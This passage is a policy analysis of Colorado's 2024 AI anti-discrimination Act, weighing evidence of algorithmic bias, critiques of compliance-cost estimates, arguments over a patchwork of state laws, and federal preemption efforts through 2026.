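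Ball's first piece of evidence was a *Washington Post* investigation that had found eight false arrests due to facial recognition. He compared these with thousands of arrests and noted that the charges were dropped in every case. But the *Post* reported at least eight, and it warned that nobody could know the true total because police rarely disclose their use of the software. Ball said he would bet that the software makes fewer such errors than people do, but admitted that he knew of no study comparing them. The 2024 Act did not include arrests among its consequential decisions, so the example is weak evidence about the harm the Act might have prevented.

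His second example is much more relevant, and he called the literature it came from "quite damning". Hospitals used software to pick patients for extra care, and it recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from data in which less money was spent on them. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the problem in *Science* in 2019. The software used predicted future costs as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

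Ball asked whether one badly designed system justified a law on the European model. The question is fair, but this case complicates his argument. An intent-based law would probably not have covered the software, and patients had no practical way to find the fault. The researchers found it because they had access to both the scores and the medical records. Correcting it also made the software better at identifying sick people, rather than producing the "false results" described in the executive order.

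In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models for hiring bias on more than 500 résumés, changing the names to suggest different races and sexes. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with women in 11 percent. Employers may not use these models, or may use them differently, so the results show a risk but don't measure how many people were harmed.

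The lending evidence is more mixed. The Lawyers' Committee cites a 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, which found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than comparable white borrowers. Lenders that relied on algorithms also charged them more, but the gap was about 40 percent smaller than at lenders that dealt with borrowers face to face. In the version published in 2022, this difference between the two kinds of lender had largely disappeared for conventional mortgages and remained only for some federally insured loans. If software is sometimes fairer than the people it replaces, a law that burdens only the software could make lending less fair. But a lender would still need to test its software to know whether it was fairer.

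The Reason Foundation argued more narrowly that nobody had documented a case of AI discrimination in Colorado. It was reasonable to ask the sponsors for one, but few companies had any duty to look for such cases or publish what they found. Evidence from elsewhere shows that the problem is real in health care and plausible in hiring. It does not give a reliable estimate of how many Coloradans the Act would have helped.

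### Whether lawsuits after the fact are enough

Existing law can apply to AI vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday for discrimination, saying its screening software had helped to reject him from more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims proceed, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. The case supports Ball, though the plaintiff had to suspect the software before he could sue.

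The Act's supporters think most people who face algorithmic discrimination never challenge it. The Lawyers' Committee says AI systems often judge people for jobs, housing and credit "without their awareness or consent". EFF valued impact assessments because they require companies to find and solve problems rather than wait for someone to come forward.

Telling people about the software solves only part of this problem. The woman the warehouse rejected might learn from a notice that a program scored her and that the gap in her work history counted against her, but not that 60 percent of men passed and only 40 percent of women did. She could demand those figures in a lawsuit, but she would need some reason to bring one. The operator already has the figures or can get them far more easily. This seems to be the best argument for a duty to test, and Ball does not answer it by appealing to existing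 law.

Supporters also complained that the Act was too weak. EFF wanted people to be able to sue over violations themselves, since no agency has the resources to pursue every one and companies sometimes capture their regulators. It said that Illinois and Texas grant similar rights over biometric data, but that people in Illinois enjoy those rights far more in practice because they can sue.

EFF also wanted to remove the presumption of reasonable care, because the presumption might make an individual's discrimination claim harder to prove. That worry seems overstated, since the presumption applied when the attorney general enforced the Act, and a plaintiff suing under Title VII would not have had to overcome it. An employer might still have shown the jury extensive assessments in its defense.

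The 2026 Act instead removed the impact assessment, so the operator no longer has to compare the pass rates, though it must still tell the woman about her score. EPIC adds that the new law exempts many of the industries likely to use such tools.

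## Compliance cost and the patchwork of state laws

A duty to test for bias can catch real discrimination and still cost more than it is worth. Several critics of the 2024 Act estimated the cost of compliance. The Act never took effect, so nobody could measure what Colorado companies spent on compliance, and each estimate is based on figures from another law or on an assumption.

### Estimates of the cost to companies

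Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that the state bills resembled the EU's AI Act closely enough to impose similar costs. He said the Center for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, had estimated that the EU law would normally add 5 to 15 percent to a company's spending on AI, and at most 17 percent. At those rates, a company that spent $200,000 a year on AI would normally pay another $10,000 to $30,000, and at most $34,000.

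That estimate predates ChatGPT and assumed that most AI systems had narrow purposes, such as screening résumés. Ball thought general-purpose chatbots could raise the cost. He added that most of the state bills exposed developers to negligence claims, and that some let individuals sue. Colorado's law did not let individuals sue. A company that used ChatGPT to draft memos would not have needed an impact assessment for that use, so the percentage fits spending on tools like the warehouse operator's hiring program better than a company's whole AI budget.

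Ball and Thierer repeated the 17 percent figure in their R Street Institute article, *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*. They also predicted that nervous managers would send every proposed use of AI through a central committee, which would discourage employees from experimenting. This effect is plausible and could matter more than the paperwork, but nobody has measured it.

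In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) instead estimated costs from hours and wages. His main source was an official study of California's privacy rules, which require some businesses to assess risks and to let people opt out of automated decisions. After talking to industry, the study's economists estimated that the first year's risk assessment would take 120 hours. At $56.40 an hour, the average of clerical, compliance and legal wages, that comes to $6,768 per business. For the rules on automated decisions, they relied more on their own judgment and estimated 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour. Together the two cost about $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, and 15 to 30 percent of that in each later year.

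Rinehart called the California figures a lower bound for other AI laws, including Colorado's, but this is uncertain because the two laws had different requirements. California's businesses had to build an opt-out, which the 2024 Act itself did not require. Colorado required that rejected applicants get reasons and a chance to appeal, which might have cost more or less than an opt-out.

His ten-year totals look wrong. In his preferred scenario, all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law comply, and he puts the present value of the risk assessments alone at $8 billion to $12 billion. But on his own inputs, the first year costs $354 million and each of the next nine costs at most 30 percent of that. At his 2 percent discount rate, the total is about $1.2 billion. His estimate of $31 billion to $49 billion for automated decisions is also about ten times too high on his inputs, so he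 seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

Rinehart also prompted three chatbots to estimate the hours as compliance officers would. Claude's and Grok's estimates for the first year of risk assessment were 400 to 580 hours, but ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 included the official estimate of 120. He took the answers as a sign that governments underestimate these costs, though he called them only a "gut check". They are weak evidence because they are not based on records of what companies spent. In a federal audit he cites, auditors found that some official paperwork estimates were far too high and others far too low.

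*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) gave the largest estimates: the Act could mean up to 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion less GDP in 2030 through its effect on the technology sector. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise, published the paper the day before the legislature's special session in August 2025.

The institute based its estimates on research into the GDPR, the EU's privacy regulation. Economists had found that after the GDPR took effect, venture-capital deals in Europe fell by at least 17 percent and the average deal raised 39.6 percent less. The institute assumed that Colorado's Act would cut the growth of venture investment by the same 17 percent, and estimated that this would mean about $50 million less investment in 2026 and 328 fewer jobs in 2030. Using 39.6 percent instead gave 764 fewer jobs, which the institute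 called a more likely scenario.

The institute got from 764 jobs to 30,359 by assuming that the Act would cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about 40 percent. No one had measured such an effect, and the institute based the 40 percent on the size of European venture deals. The sector also includes many companies that have nothing to do with hiring, lending or any other consequential decision. The institute's summary gives lost personal income as $8.9 billion, but the body of the report gives that figure for lost business sales and puts lost income at $4.1 billion.

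The institute modeled the cost to deployers by assuming a 1 percent rise in production costs in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Using a commercial model of Colorado's economy, it estimated that this would lead to about 40,000 lost jobs and more than $4 billion of lost GDP in 2030. It chose 1 percent partly because it had little data, and called the choice "highly conservative".

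The 1 percent figure does not look conservative. For a hospital that spends $500 million a year, it comes to $5 million, enough to pay for more than 120 first-year compliance projects every year at California's highest official figure of about $40,000 each. The institute's list of affected tasks also included some far outside the Act's scope, such as teachers' use of "computers, audio-visual aids, and other equipment".

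The institute's separate estimate for personnel decisions is smaller. The institute assumed that spending on human-resources technology would rise by 10 percent, or $99.4 million, and projected 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. But it took the 10 percent from research on how many work tasks language models could affect, which does not measure compliance costs.

None of these estimates accounts for the savings from Colorado's small-deployer exemption. The Common Sense Institute mentioned exceptions for small businesses but applied its 1 percent figure to entire industries. Rinehart's count leaves out many small firms, but only because California's privacy law doesn't cover them.

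The estimates also leave out the benefits of reducing discrimination. The institute said it generally did not analyze effects on consumers, and Rinehart acknowledged that the costs might be worth paying. Ball called the benefits "modest" but did not estimate their value. Some of the benefits would have gone to the companies themselves, since an employer gains if its software stops rejecting good workers.

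### The state's own costs

Colorado's government would also have been a deployer, with its own compliance costs. In 2024 the legislature's nonpartisan staff budgeted nothing for the Act because it did not clearly apply to any existing state system. Vendors then added generative AI to ordinary software that agencies use.

By September 2025, the state's technology office had requested $5.4 million a year and 33 staff to review its systems, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025). The courts requested $839,000, partly to modify software that assigns risk scores to people on probation. The agencies submitted these figures for a failed bill that would have narrowed the Act, but the legislative staff treated them as costs of the Act itself. The figures are requests, and legislators had not been generous with earlier ones, giving the courts half a position when they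 asked for seven.

### Who should do the assessments

Rodriguez thought critics exaggerated the burden. "It's like my bill requires a risk assessment. Is that onerous?" he asked on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast. For many large companies, it probably isn't. Stauss noted in the same conversation that European and Colorado privacy laws already require similar assessments. He also said that companies often write two versions of an assessment, one for outsiders and one under attorney-client privilege, so legal fees could be higher than a simple count of hours suggests.

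The answer is different for small firms, as Rodriguez partly conceded when he said the sponsors had not consulted them enough. The exemption would have helped a florist with ten employees who bought a standard hiring tool, but not a five-person startup that sold such a tool or a business with sixty employees.

In May 2025 Weiser told legislators that the Act should perhaps require deployers only to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions, and leave the impact assessments to developers. He reasoned that so much ordinary software now contains AI that the Act would cover many organizations unprepared for it, and that policing them all would overwhelm his office. He also wanted to exempt young companies with no more than $10 million in capital and $5 million in revenue, and to delay the Act for a year.

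This would have been cheaper, because one assessment by a vendor could serve hundreds of customers. But the vendor in the warehouse example cannot know who will apply to a particular warehouse or what score the operator will require for an interview, and both affect how many women pass. A developer's assessment could catch a badly designed penalty for gaps in work history and still miss a disparity that arises only at one employer.

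The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, shared free-market groups' worry about growth. In its paper *Revisiting Colorado's AI Law*, Mandel (2025) wrote that the Act "could paralyze Colorado's tech-driven economic growth". He did not estimate the damage, but noted that the state's internet and software industries had added more than 20,000 jobs since 2019. The Common Sense Institute's highest estimate of job losses exceeds that gain, though it also includes losses in other industries.

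### The patchwork argument

Thierer had raised Mandel's other objection, that state AI laws would conflict with one another, as soon as Polis signed the Act. Writing for the R Street Institute, he predicted that other states would pass their own variations of Colorado's law and that companies would have to pay to comply with each one. He expected small developers to suffer most. He wanted Congress to preempt state laws, as he says it largely did for computing and online commerce in the 1990s. Although he signed the Act, Polis also asked in his signing statement for "a needed cohesive federal approach" to limit such state laws.

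Rodriguez had heard the same complaint about privacy laws. On the podcast he replied that companies usually pick the strictest state's rule and follow it everywhere. Websites showed cookie notices to people in states that did not require them, he said, because that was easier than treating each state separately. If he is right, later similar laws would cost a company much less than the first.

Rodriguez's reply works when one state's rules are a stricter version of another's, but less well when the rules differ in kind. Stauss, who was broadly sympathetic to Rodriguez, said that state laws on children's privacy had become "a complete disaster" and that a company sometimes could not comply with two states' rules at once. Another objection is that if companies everywhere follow the strictest state, that state's legislature sets policy for people who cannot vote for it. R Street Institute's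 *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* argues that states may regulate how their own residents use AI but should not dictate its development for the whole country.

Rodriguez said he would welcome a federal law if it set a floor that states could exceed. He opposed a moratorium on state laws because it would remove Congress's incentive to act. In 2025 he, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues argued in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees* that the real choice was between state laws and almost no law at all. They called the costs of regulation "relatively modest" and faulted Thierer and his co-author Kevin Frazier for not estimating them, but they gave no estimate either. They also argued that trillion-dollar companies could easily absorb the expense, which does not show that a startup could.

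### The dispute over the Future of Privacy Forum

The multistate group was supposed to prevent a patchwork by giving legislators common definitions, but Ball thought it was spreading European law. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that nearly every legislator on its steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, often with identical language, and that Future of Privacy Forum staff had written articles supporting the bills. He found it hard to believe that the Forum was an entirely neutral facilitator, and said it was in many ways exporting European technology regulation to American legislatures.

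The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) said it had convened more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states as a neutral party. On 25 February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that it worked to import European-style rules and said such rules would not suit the United States. He wrote that lawmakers drove the agenda and that the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill, whose Republican sponsor had worked with a conservative think tank. He then withdrew the Forum from the group of lawmakers to protect its reputation for neutrality.

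Ball is right about the borrowing, which Rodriguez acknowledged. The evidence against the Forum is weaker. In the IAPP letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the group's legislators had openly announced a plan to release model bills, so shared wording does not show that the Forum wrote it. Still, an organization can influence legislators without drafting anything, by picking speakers, running meetings and employing people who praise the resulting bills.

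Ball's charge is also in tension with the patchwork argument, because the more closely states copied one another, the less a company would have to spend on each new law. A critic can reasonably object to a bad uniform rule, but that objection doesn't concern differences among state laws.

### What became of the similar bills

In February 2025 Ball listed ten other states considering laws much like Colorado's: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. He warned that, without a major change of course, AI would become the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history within a year or two.

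Virginia came closest to copying Colorado. Its legislature passed a bill on 20 February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, even though many considered it friendlier to business than Colorado's Act, as Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* notes. National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) puts the bill's cost at nearly $30 million for AI developers, while CIO Dive reports an estimate of $290 million from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

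In Texas, the sponsor replaced his bill that March with a version that "massively curtails its original provisions", according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. The law Texas enacted in June bans building or using AI with intent to discriminate, and disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Connecticut also scaled back its bill. In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute cited a count of only four states with broad AI laws: Colorado, California, Texas and Utah. None of the other eight states on Ball's list had passed one.

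Thierer was right that legislators would try to copy Colorado's law, but few succeeded, and Colorado then repealed it. Ball's forecast did not come true either, although it was conditional, and the opposition that he and Thierer encouraged may be part of the reason.

A national vendor of hiring software still has to consider Texas's ban on intentional discrimination, New York City's audits, California's rules on automated decisions and, from January, Colorado's notices and explanations. These rules mostly add tasks rather than contradict one another. The vendor's problem is real, but much smaller than one might infer from the more than 1,000 pending state AI bills that R Street cited in August 2025, because many of those bills covered other subjects, such as deepfakes.

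### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has not given Thierer and Polis the preemption they wanted. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House leaders considered using the annual defense bill instead that November. This attempt also failed. Under the executive order that followed in December, states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband money, but the order could not repeal those laws.

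In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would preempt only new state duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, according to a July summary from Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed preserving any state law more protective than the federal one.

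Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes that bill as the leading one before a Democratic House takes over in January. Trahan's version is close to the federal floor Rodriguez said he wanted. Even the earlier text preserved state rules for businesses that use AI, so it would leave in place Colorado's new duties on employers, lenders and landlords.
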